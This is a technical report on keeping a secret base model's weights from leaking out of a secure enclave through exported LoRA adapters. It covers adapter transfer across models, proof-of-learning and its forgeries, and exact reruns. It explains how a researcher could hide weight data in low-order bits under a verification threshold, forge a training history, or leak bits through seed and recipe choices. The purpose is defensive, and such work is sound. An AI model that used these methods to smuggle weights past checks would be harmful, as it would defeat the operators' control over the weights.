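If the noise is a tenth as large as the parameters, each parameter can carry at most 3.3 bits, and the thief needs at least 34 files. If the noise is as large as the parameters, the limit falls to half a bit and the thief needs at least 224 files, but the adapter may no longer be useful. The operator can find a tolerable level inside the enclave by increasing the noise until the adapter's results begin to suffer. These limits apply to one noisy copy of an adapter, because averaging several copies with fresh noise cancels it out, as it does for gradients.

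An operator can prune an adapter by lowering its rank, which means computing the SVD of BA and keeping only the components that the declared task needs. Going from rank 16 to rank 4 cuts every capacity in the table of files to a quarter. This should reduce performance only slightly where a low rank is enough, as Thinking Machines found it to be for reinforcement learning.

Thellier and colleagues (2026) suggest reordering neurons as a stronger defence, but do not test it. Reordering moves a complete model's numbers to new positions without changing its behaviour, which confuses a recipient who expects to find data in particular places. An adapter's numbers can be changed in a similar way without touching the base model. For example, the column B = (−0.1, −0.1) and the row A = (1, 2) have the same product as (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.5, 1). At rank r, the operator can multiply B by any invertible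 r × r matrix and A by its inverse. This changes nearly every number in the file but, apart from rounding, leaves the adapter's effect the same. In principle, though, it removes very little capacity for hidden data. For a 4,096-wide matrix at rank 16, the operator chooses only 256 numbers, while the adapter has 131,072, and whatever training has put into the product BA stays there.

Differentially private training, with the clipping and noise described earlier, could hinder a researcher who plants data in the training set. The researcher can weaken this protection by repeating the data across many examples, and private training does not help if the researcher's code can change the finished file. Brännvall and colleagues note that a strict privacy limit often makes a large model's predictions too imprecise, so developers choose a looser one. Thellier and colleagues did not include private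 training in their 2026 tests.

All these steps also hinder honest research, because the released adapter differs slightly from the one the researcher studied. A small change in accuracy may not matter to a customer, but it can matter to a researcher trying to explain why particular numbers in the adapter cause a behaviour. The operator can reduce this problem by letting the researcher repeat the main measurements on the cleaned adapter before release.

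An operator also needs to know how well a check or cleaning step works. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a failed attempt to extract data is weak evidence, because the test may have been too insensitive. They recommend first trying each test on cases where the answer is known, and reporting the smallest leak it can detect. For adapters, the operator's own staff could put a known, harmless payload into test files and measure how much of it remains readable after cleaning. The result would apply only to the kinds of hiding the staff had tried, whereas the limits from file size, rounding and noise apply to every kind.

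## Whether an adapter is useful without its base model

Even an adapter with nothing hidden in it contains a trained skill. If no close relative of its base model is public, it is largely true that nobody can run the adapter without the base or move its skill to a different model. But the adapter can still reveal information about its training data, so an operator cannot assume it is safe to release just because the base model stays in the enclave.

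### Why an adapter depends on its base

An adapter adds γB(Ax) to a layer's output, where x is the activation that enters the layer. Training fits A to the activations of one model. In the running example, A is the row (1, 2), B is the column (−0.1, −0.1), γ is 1 and x is (1, 2). Ax is 5, so the adapter subtracts 0.5 from each entry of the layer's output, changing it from (4, 5) to (3.5, 4.5).

Suppose a second model represents the same text as (2, −1), with the two numbers swapped and one sign flipped. Then Ax is 2 − 2 = 0 and the adapter does nothing.

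Separately trained models differ in much this way, which is why Kawamoto and colleagues found almost no overlap between adapters for the same task when their base models came from separate pretraining runs.

An adapter often won't load on a different base model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a phone user's personal adapter when the manufacturer replaces the phone's language model. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, and three quarters of the new model's layers use a different kind of attention with different matrices. As a result, much of the old adapter has no matching matrices to attach to.

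### Old adapters on updated models

An outsider who has an adapter but not its secret base might try it on a similar public model. Nobody seems to have tested that directly, but companies face much the same problem whenever they update a base model that already has adapters. The simplest response is to attach the old adapter to the new model unchanged. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this PortLLM, after an earlier paper that proposed it.

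They simulated an update by training Llama-3.1-8B further on a public instruction dataset. Chen and colleagues used real updates to the Qwen and Phi models. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) copied adapters from the image generator SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it, after matching the most similar layers. The last column of the table gives the old adapter's gain as a share of the gain from an adapter trained on the new model.

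| Old model → new model | Task | Without the old adapter | With the old adapter | With a newly trained adapter | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → same model, trained further | Sorting posts into 20 topics | 3.7 | 35.6 | 76.2 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → same model, trained further | MMLU questions | 24.5 | 52.4 | 81.4 | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B → later release, same architecture | Predicting a user's film tags | 44.5 | 51.6 | 58.3 | 51% |
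| SDXL → SSD-1B | Drawing a particular object | 52.1 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 88% |
| Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-4-mini | Predicting a user's film tags | 26.3 | about 26.5 | 57.2 | 1% |

An adapter keeps roughly half or more of its benefit when the new model descends directly from the old one. It keeps almost none of that benefit on Phi-4-mini, where only some of its matrices had the right shape and the copied parts changed 107 of 2,555 answers.

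These percentages are rough. The drawing score measures how closely the generated images resemble pictures of the object, and a second measure of resemblance gave a share of 66%. For the Qwen update, the comparison without the old adapter used a general film-tagging adapter, so the 51% refers only to what the model had learned about one person.

The Llama figures are the least certain. Xu and colleagues treat a plain sum of the base update and the old adapter as naive reuse, but their later formula seems to add the update to a model that already contains it. If they used that formula here, naive reuse may work better than the table suggests. Llama-3.1-8B also normally scores above 60% on MMLU, so a score at the level of guessing suggests that the adapter mainly taught it the expected answer format. An adapter that teaches a format may keep working after an update better than one that teaches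 a harder skill. The simulated update was also a rank-64 adapter, which is a smaller change than a company would usually make.

The kind of update matters as well as its size. In another test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama on four kinds of text in turn and tried the old adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than on the original model but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it worked best after the last, even though the model had by then been through the most training. They suggest this is because the news articles used in that stage resembled the original pretraining text.

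### Translating an adapter with paired activations

If the difficulty is that two models represent the same text by different numbers, someone who has both models can work out the conversion. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, do this by running the same text through both and recording the activations that enter each layer. The activations of the adapter's original model form the rows of a matrix X_src, and those of the new model form the rows of X_tgt. They look for a square matrix T that satisfies

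X_tgt T ≈ X_src

Least squares gives

T = (X_tgtᵀ X_tgt + λI)⁻¹ X_tgtᵀ X_src

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The translated adapter is then

A' = ATᵀ, B' = B

In the example, suppose the original model represents two pieces of text as (1, 2) and (1, 0), and the new model represents them as (2, −1) and (0, −1). With λ = 0, T has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and A' is (2, −1). A' gives 2·2 + (−1)(−1) = 5 for the first text and 1 for the second, the same values A gave in the original model.

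This fixes only the input side. B expresses its correction in the original model's output coordinates, so a model whose outputs are arranged differently would need a second translation. Dinh and colleagues leave B unchanged, which is reasonable because they move adapters from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of the same model that also handles images.

The conversion needs little text. Dinh and colleagues used 461 passages totaling 65,102 word-pieces. T depends only on the two models, so the same matrices work for every adapter moved between them. But the conversion requires a lot of activations. Those from the original model take up about 39 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, more than twice the size of the model. Anyone who got that many activations out of an enclave could also use them to solve for the secret weights.

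The results are weak evidence of how well the translation works, because Dinh and colleagues trained each translated adapter on the new model before testing it, for eight passes through up to 3,000 examples. On ten text tasks, these adapters averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for adapters that started from scratch and had the same amount of training, a gain of 1.17 points before rounding. One task gained 4.6 points, and the other nine gained 0.8 on average.

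Even that gain may not come from the translation. The adapters trained from scratch all had rank 16, while the borrowed ones had ranks from 8 to 128, so the two groups differed in capacity. Dinh and colleagues don't report scores for borrowed adapters without translation, or for translated adapters without retraining. The results were also noisy. On one product-rating task, the gain was 5.0 points in one run and −3.0 in another. The runs differed only in task order, which should not have affected the result because no run reused an adapter from an earlier task.

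### Translating an adapter with the base's weights

Other methods use the weight matrices of both models instead of their activations, and most of them need no training data.

Cross-LoRA, by Xia and colleagues, computes the 320 strongest singular directions of each weight matrix in both models. It then looks for a linear map that turns the old model's directions U_s into the new model's directions U_t, and does the same for the directions on the input side. With Ũ and Ṽ for the mapped directions, the new change to the weights is

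ΔW_t = ŨŨᵀ ΔW_s ṼṼᵀ

Xia and colleagues report an average gain over the base model of 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the new model, and conclude that the two are close. However, the sixteen results in their table average 0.67% and 1.32%. Twelve of the sixteen transferred adapters scored within 0.3% of the model with no adapter. Even the directly trained adapters barely helped, so these tests can hardly distinguish a successful transfer from one that did nothing.

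The formula gives a reason to expect very little. The old model's singular directions are perpendicular to each other, so a map that turns them exactly into the new model's directions always exists. Ũ then equals U_t, and the same holds on the input side. The formula therefore only deletes the parts of the old change outside the new model's 320 strongest directions and leaves the rest untranslated. If the two models' directions are unrelated, it would keep about 1% of the change's energy for a 3,072-wide square matrix, since (320/3,072)² ≈ 0.01. When the models have different widths, the formula as printed multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match.

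Adapters transfer better between closely related models. In *LORA-X*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) designed an adapter for easy transfer. It can only change the sizes of the 320 strongest singular directions already in a weight matrix. To move it, they re-express the change in terms of the new model's singular directions. A style adapter for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.307 for image quality after moving to a slimmed-down version of that model, compared with 0.296 for an adapter trained there from the start. Copying the 320 changes across without re-expressing them gave 0.124.

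The same procedure did not work for ordinary LoRA adapters. A rank-32 adapter scored 0.247 after the move, compared with 0.315 for one trained on the slimmed-down model. That model scored 0.238 without any adapter, according to a later paper by the same group, so the procedure had removed almost all of the moved adapter's effect.

The later method, ProLoRA, works on ordinary adapters. It splits the adapter's weight change into a part that lies within the old weight matrix's directions and a part outside them, then projects each onto the corresponding directions of the new model. Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved an origami-style adapter from SDXL to SSD-1B and measured the style distance between the resulting images and those from an adapter trained on SSD-1B, where 0 means identical styles. The distance was 0.239 without an adapter, between 0.166 and 0.197 with a plain copy, and 0.025 with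 ProLoRA.

Both methods transfer adapters only within families of related models. In the LoRA-X paper, Farhadzadeh and colleagues estimated the difficulty of transfer from the overlap between the models' singular directions. The estimated difficulty was low within the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family and within the SDXL family but higher between the two, and they left transfer between families to future work.

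LoRA-X may also interest an operator because its adapter can consist of only 320 numbers per matrix. In the experiment above, the adapter took up 0.16 megabytes, compared with 34 for the rank-32 LoRA. The numbers are meaningless without the secret singular directions, and a file that small has little room for hidden data. But the operator needs to check the file format, because the adapter file in Farhadzadeh and colleagues' sample code includes the singular directions themselves. Such a file would reveal the 320 strongest directions of every secret matrix it covers.

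ReLoRA, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the weights of the old and new base models to speed up retraining. It starts from a weighted sum of the old adapter and a compressed copy of the change from the old base to the new one. It tries 20 pairs of coefficients on a small set of examples, then trains the best combination further. On the topic-sorting task, coefficients of 1.9 for the old adapter and 0.6 for the base's change raised the score from 35.6% to 77.2%, about the same as an adapter trained from scratch. On a test of logical inference between sentences, ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours for training from scratch.

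### Copying the skill through the model's answers

A third approach does not need the adapter file. Someone records the answers the old model gives with its adapter, then trains an adapter on a different model to give the same answers. Dinh and colleagues describe an early version, Trans-LoRA (2024), in which the old model writes practice questions from a few examples and a filter picks the useful ones. Since only answers pass between the models, they can have completely different layers, widths and vocabularies. Xia and colleagues report that Trans-LoRA works between model families.

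Chen and colleagues tested this approach most thoroughly. Their personal adapters had learned how 19 people tag films, choosing from 15 tags. For each film description, the old model with the personal adapter produces a probability for every tag. A new adapter on the new model, starting from a general film-tagging adapter, then learns to match these probabilities. The table gives the accuracy on films the models had not seen.

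| Setting | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model, general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New model, taught on the user's past films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| New model, taught on public film descriptions | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| New model, taught on descriptions it wrote itself | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
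| New model, taught by the old model without the personal adapter | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |

The answers transferred nearly all of the personal skill, even when the film descriptions had nothing to do with the user. The last row confirms that the skill came from the personal adapter, because the new model gained little or nothing from the old model's answers without it. By contrast, a published method for mapping the adapter's weights from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini scored 8.9%, far below the 26.3% that the new model scored with no adapter. Chen and colleagues had to implement that method themselves.

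The probabilities for one film take up 30 bytes, so the answers for all 512 public descriptions take up about 15 kilobytes, compared with 35 megabytes for a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B. Skills that involve free text are harder to copy this way. On a headline-writing task, with 512 of the user's own articles as prompts, the new 2-billion-parameter model recovered 78% of the personal adapter's benefit.

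Withholding the adapter file therefore doesn't protect an adapted model's skill if the operator lets people query the model. The answers also pass on some of the base model's abilities, which the adapter file does not contain.

### What an outsider would need

The methods differ most in what they require from the adapter's original base model, and this decides whether an outsider can use them:

| Method | How close the two models were | Needed from the original base | Also needed |
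|---|---|---|---|
| PortLLM | Same model before and after an update | Nothing | – |
| ReLoRA | Same model before and after an update | Its weights | Task data and retraining |
| LoRA-X | Related image models; two TinyLlama versions | Its weights | A specially trained adapter |
| ProLoRA | Related image models; two TinyLlama versions | Its weights | – |
| Cross-LoRA | Small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Its weights | – |
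| GRAFT | A language model and its image-reading version | Its activations | Task data and retraining |
| Trans-LoRA | Different model families | Its answers with the adapter | A few example questions |
| Heirloom | Successive generations of one family | Its answers with the adapter | Prompts and a general adapter |

Someone who has only the adapter file from an enclave lacks the secret model's weights, activations and answers. PortLLM can transfer an adapter to a new model without these, but only if the new model is closely related to the secret one. So if the company trained its base model from scratch and never released a version of it, an ordinary adapter is almost useless to an outsider who wants the skill it adds.

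If the secret model began as a public one, as Cursor's Composer 2 did, an outsider can instead attach the adapter to that public model. This moves the adapter backwards, from the later model to the earlier one, whereas most of the experiments above moved it forwards. Of those experiments, only the ones in the two papers by Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved adapters backwards on a language model, from a version of TinyLlama pretrained on 3 trillion tokens to one pretrained on 2.5 trillion. In the ProLoRA paper, which tested ordinary adapters, an adapter copied without any translation scored 0.763 on a standard text-generation test, and one trained on the earlier version scored 0.788. The paper gives no score for the earlier version without an adapter, so it's unclear how much of the skill the copied adapter kept, but it did not break the model.

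The public starting point also gives the outsider a rough substitute for the secret weights and activations that the translation methods need. The substitute is better the less the company's own training changed the model. Reinforcement learning changes it very little, while long continued pretraining changes it much more. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods with a substitute for the original base.

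An operator can measure this risk before approving a release by attaching the adapter to the public starting point inside the enclave and running the declared task. If the score rises well above the public model's own score, the release gives the skill to everyone. The result is a lower limit on the risk, because a recipient with some task data could train the adapter further. In the SDXL experiments, a translated adapter needed 250 training steps on the new model to do about as well as a fresh one did after 1,000.

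A researcher inside the enclave is in a stronger position than an outsider. If she can load a public model next to the secret one, she can fit the matrix T there and export A', which has the same size and format as an ordinary adapter. The 39 gigabytes of activations never leave the enclave, so they would not trigger a cap on exports. An operator could detect the translation by running A' on the secret model, where it should no longer work properly unless the two models are close.

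However, she would usually gain little. An adapter's skill comes mostly from the training data, so a researcher who has the data can train an adapter on the public model without any translation. The adapter also lacks what the base model learned in pretraining. If fine-tuning makes a strong model better at writing chemistry reports, the adapter holds the change in how the model writes them but not the chemistry. The transfer matters more when the training data included the secret model's answers, or when the recipient has the adapter but cannot get the data.

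### Training data inside an adapter

Keeping the base model secret does much less to protect the training data. Rane's and Paul's classifiers showed that some information about that data can be read from the adapter's weights without any base model. Data that a researcher has deliberately hidden in the weights can also be read without one.

Recovering what an adapter learned in ordinary training normally requires the base model or a close relative. With one of these, the film-tagging adapters may reveal many of their users' tags. Each user's adapter had learned from between 69 and about 190 tagged films. When Chen and colleagues ran the old model on those films again, its first choice largely reproduced the user's own tags, and it matched them more often than on films it had not seen. They therefore treat the adapter as personal data and keep it on the phone. They also warn that an attacker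 may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training set.

Even at the lowest rate that Tan and colleagues measured, the rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B can store about as much text as several novels. Ordinary training uses only part of that capacity for exact wording, but repeated passages are the most likely to be memorized.

Safety researchers may fine-tune a model on hazardous material, such as laboratory protocols, to test for dangerous abilities by seeing how much it could learn. The resulting adapter may encode parts of that material, which anyone with the base model could retrieve by running the two together and asking questions. Those people may include other researchers in the same enclave, the company's staff and anyone who steals the weights.

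The protection can also end, because an operator cannot recall a released adapter and its secret base may later become public. The base could be stolen, or the company could decide to publish it, as Thinking Machines planned to do with Inkling 2 Small. Anyone with a copy of the adapter could then use it and try to extract any training data it had memorized.

An operator should therefore release an adapter under the same rules as its training data, whether or not the base model is public. For hazardous material, that usually means keeping the adapter in the enclave and exporting only the test results. Training with clipping and noise is better suited to protecting personal records than to protecting weights, because it was designed to protect such records.

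## Checking that an adapter came from its declared training run

A rule that ties an adapter's release to its training data works only if the adapter came from that data. A researcher could declare a harmless dataset and hand over a file that she made or altered in some other way. If the operator can confirm that the declared run produces the file, the researcher can hide much less in it. Most methods for confirming this were developed to settle disputes over who trained a model, or for customers who pay someone else to do the training.

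### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to help a company show that it had trained a model, for example after a thief claimed to own it. The thief has the final weights but not the history of the run. Their scheme works as follows:

1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps. The trainer also records the settings, which examples went into each step, and a *hash* of those examples (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change).
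2. The checker tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers from the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
3. For each pass through the data, the checker sorts the stretches between checkpoints by how far the weights moved and picks the few largest. False records are most likely to contain big jumps.
4. For each chosen stretch, the checker loads the first checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded examples, and measures the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint.
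5. The checker accepts the record if every distance is below a threshold.

Despite its name, the scheme gives evidence and not a mathematical proof.

The threshold is necessary because two runs of the same recipe rarely give identical results. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and between types of chip.

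These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them for a small image classifier on a scale where 1 is the distance between two separately trained models. Repeating a single step gave a difference of 0.001, and repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave 0.955. Software settings meant to make the calculation repeatable only reduced the full-run difference to 0.569. The scheme therefore repeats short stretches of training and tolerates small differences.

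### Forged records

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false records for small image classifiers. The records passed the check and took less computing than honest training.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is a reply from a team that included all seven original authors. The team found that Zhang's forgeries worked only with certain settings of the check, but it also found forgeries that did not depend on those settings and needed much less computing. The least demanding needed almost no computing because the forger did no training. It exploited the slack in the threshold and passed even when the checker repeated every stretch of training. Another exploited the rule that the checker repeats only the largest updates.

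A threshold that shrinks with the size of each update stopped every forgery known at the time. But Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure against new forgeries, because nobody has a precise theory of how rounding errors affect training.

Much like these forgers, a researcher who has hidden data in an adapter has a finished file and needs a plausible training history for it.

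### How much data fits under the threshold

Hiding data can be even easier than forging a training history. If the check allows the final file to differ slightly from the rerun, someone can submit an accurate record and hide data within that difference. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues set the threshold for this difference at 0.008 on the scale above, about 1% of the length of the model's weight vector.

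If an operator applies a 1% threshold to an adapter with 32-bit numbers, a researcher could fill half the file with other data and still pass the check, because replacing the last 16 bits of a number changes it by less than 0.8%. For the rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-1.7B, that is 35 megabytes per file, so seven files would hold the compressed copy of the base model. These files would still work as adapters, unlike the seven in the earlier estimate, which held only hidden data.

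Halving the threshold removes only one bit per number from what the researcher can use to hide data. Converting the file's numbers to 16 bits before release removes all 16 replaced bits. Even then, the researcher can change the last remaining bit of each number and stay within 1%, which is enough to hide 2.2 megabytes per file, or a full copy in about 112 files.

### Exact reruns

If the rerun matches the file bit for bit, the operator needs no threshold and this hiding place disappears. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer calculates with extra precision and rounds after each operation. When a value lies close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, with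 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Other researchers fix the order of every addition so that all chips round the same way. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues used this method to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters at Gensyn, which builds tools for decentralized training. They published the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result exactly. The fixed order makes the arithmetic slower. *Verde* (2025), which uses the same library of operations, has several servers run the same job and estimates the total cost at two to ten times that of the job alone.

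An enclave operator has an easier task, because the original job and the rerun can use the same type of chip. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat runs exactly on one type of GPU without recording any roundings. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 steps of LoRA training bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For an exact match, each checkpoint has to include the adapter, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset.

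In their system, the trainer must submit hashes of all the records before learning which steps the auditor will repeat. But random checks are weak against a single false step. If an auditor repeats 10 steps of a 200-step run, the chance of picking a single altered step is 5%. If ten steps were altered, the chance of picking at least one is 41%. Choosing steps with unusual losses or update sizes instead cut auditing time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of cheating, but raised it by 38% for a third that left few such signs. Since a researcher can hide data in the last step alone, an operator who wants to release an adapter should rerun the whole job.

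### Other ways to check a run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives a way to check, without repeating the training, whether a model was trained on its declared data. Language models fit the examples they have just seen unusually well, and the effect fades as training goes on. A checker can therefore measure the loss on a sample of the declared examples at each checkpoint and see whether it drops at the right moment. This adds about 1.3% to the computation used in training. The test caught the known forgeries of proof-of-learning, but Choi and colleagues say it misses small additions to the data and small changes to the weights. Hiding data in the last bits of an adapter changes the weights only slightly, so the test would probably miss it.

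A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic certificate that lets a checker verify a calculation without seeing its inputs. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA adapters of rank 8 and 16, so a 1,000-step run would need roughly five to nine hours of proving. The finished proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves whole fine-tuning runs on models with billions of parameters.

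With hardware attestation, the chip signs a statement of which code it ran. Srivastava and colleagues note that attestation slows training and that the client loses all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

| Check | Largest model | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning, Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, 23 million parameters | Repeating the chosen stretches | Any change within the threshold |
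| Tests of declared data, Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of training | Small changes to data or weights |
| Recorded roundings, Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the checker | Choices among close roundings |
| Fixed order of operations, Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | Slower arithmetic | Steps that nobody repeats |
| Exact LoRA reruns, Xia and colleagues | 14 billion | Repeating the chosen steps | Steps that nobody repeats |
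| Zero-knowledge proofs | Billions | 17–31 seconds per step | Anything the proof leaves out |
| Hardware attestation | Whatever the protected chips can run | Some loss of speed | Everything, if a signing key leaks |

Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the checker must not see the model. An enclave operator owns the model and can rerun the training job instead, which takes less computation. Proofs and attestation are more useful to outsiders who don't trust the operator, such as readers who want to know whether a published adapter came from the model named in the paper.

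### What an exact match proves

An exact match proves that the declared recipe produces this file from the secret weights, but not that the recipe is harmless. The gradient of the loss ½‖θ‖² is a copy of the model, and every rerun reproduces it exactly. The same is true of a PiSSA adapter, which starts as a copy of W's largest singular components. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude training data that are harmful but truthfully declared. The check is still useful because a reviewer can read a short recipe but not 35 megabytes of numbers.

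Even a recipe that looks harmless can leak information about the weights if the researcher chose it after seeing them. Suppose the operator would accept either of two *seeds*, the numbers that start the random number generator. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that runs of the same procedure from different random starts reach different, equally valid parameters. The researcher can use the first seed if a certain bit of the secret weights is 0 and the second if it is 1. A recipient who can tell which seed she used learns that bit. An exact rerun does not detect the leak, because either adapter passes it.

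If the operator would accept N different recipes, her choice can convey at most

log₂ N bits

on top of whatever the recipes reveal by their nature. The limit holds because exact reruns leave her only N possible files for a given set of weights. Nobody seems to have published this argument for exported adapters, but Srivastava and colleagues count choices in the same way. In their scheme the checker copies the trainer's close roundings, so a trainer who can decide n of them can choose among 2ⁿ models, which amounts to n bits.

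| What the researcher may choose | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of five adapter ranks | 5 | 2.3 |
| A 32-bit seed | 4.3 billion | 32 |
| Which 10,000 of 20,000 examples to use | about 2^19,992 | about 20,000 |
| The order of 10,000 examples | 10,000! | about 118,000 |
| 10 megabytes of newly written training text | up to 2^80,000,000 | up to 80 million |

The compressed copy of Qwen3-1.7B is about 2 billion bits, so leaking it through seeds alone would take 61 million adapters. Leaking it through freely written training data could take as few as 25 datasets, but it would take more if the text had to read like ordinary writing, which can hold far less hidden data.

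The recipient also has to find out what the researcher chose. If she publishes her recipe and data with her results, as good scientific practice requires, the recipient can read her choices there. Otherwise the recipient has to infer them from the adapter. Rane's classifier identified which of 18 datasets had produced an adapter, in effect recovering log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits.

### Fixing the recipe and rerunning the job

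If the researcher submits the full recipe and data before she has seen anything computed from the secret weights, her choices cannot leak information about those weights, because she does not have any yet. But few projects can work this way, because researchers usually need to try several recipes before they find one that works.

The operator could instead let her run experiments inside the enclave and then ask her for a short final recipe. The recipe would list settings for the operator's own training program and refer to data files she brought in at the start. If it fits in 2 kilobytes, her choices can convey at most 16,000 bits, even though the adapter takes up 35 megabytes. Leaking Qwen3-1.7B would then take about 122,000 adapters.

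The recipe must not contain free-form code, since a program that copies weights into the output can fit in 2 kilobytes. If she trains on answers that the secret model generated inside the enclave, the rerun should generate them again from the same prompts. If she sorts 20,000 answers by hand into those to keep and those to drop, her choices can carry up to 20,000 bits.

The operator should draw the seed after the researcher has submitted the recipe. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from a hash of the dataset, so that changing a single example changes all the random numbers. They also add a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, which allows several experiments on the same data but leaves the trainer free to choose those 32 bits. Having the operator draw the seed removes that freedom, provided that the operator also limits retries. A researcher who can request 1,024 runs and pick one adapter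 to release can still convey 10 bits, but each further bit requires twice as many runs, so she cannot convey many more.

The operator also has to generate the adapter's starting values. Some recipes load them from a file, and an exact rerun from that file would reproduce whatever the researcher had put there. In the Qwen3-1.7B example, the starting values of A take up 17 megabytes, and much of A survives training. Testing whether the starting values look random, as Jia and colleagues do for starting weights, would not help much because well-compressed data also look random.

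The operator can then run the recipe and release the resulting file instead of the researcher's. Nothing she wrote into her own copy leaves the enclave, so the comparison, the threshold and the exact arithmetic are unnecessary. This takes one extra training run, which is small for most adapters. The new file will differ from the one she studied, so she should repeat her main measurements on it, as she would if the operator had cleaned an adapter with noise or rounding. A result that disappears with a new seed was probably not reliable.

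Rerunning the job limits only what a researcher can convey through her choices. The operator still has to count how much an ordinary adapter reveals and refuse recipes designed to copy weights.

### Keeping the adapter inside

The simplest alternative is to keep the adapter in the enclave and let the researcher query it there. The operator then doesn't need to check where the adapter came from. A thousand 500-word answers total about 3 megabytes, less than a tenth of the adapter's size, and a reviewer can read them. The answers can still leak planted data or pass on skills, but they count towards a cap on exports.

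Researchers lose less than they might expect, since nobody outside can run the adapter without the base model or a close relative, but they can no longer study its numbers freely. Paul's work on how training goals show up in the singular values and directions of adapters needed the files themselves. An operator can run such an analysis internally and release the results, which can be small. For example, a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has 3,136 singular values, which take up about 6 kilobytes. This works well when researchers know what they want to measure, but it is slow when they are still looking for patterns.

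Other scientists also can no longer check her work without the operator's permission. If the operator publishes a 32-byte hash of the adapter, later visitors can confirm they are testing the same file. But the operator can still end access at any time, as OpenAI is doing with its customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1.

Keeping the adapter inside the enclave is also awkward when the researcher is evaluating the operator's own model. The operator can see her questions, and an unfavourable finding may depend on an adapter that only the operator can run. Releasing the adapter would not solve this, because outsiders would still need the base model to reproduce the behaviour. An independent body with its own access to the enclave could rerun the tests without a copy of the adapter.
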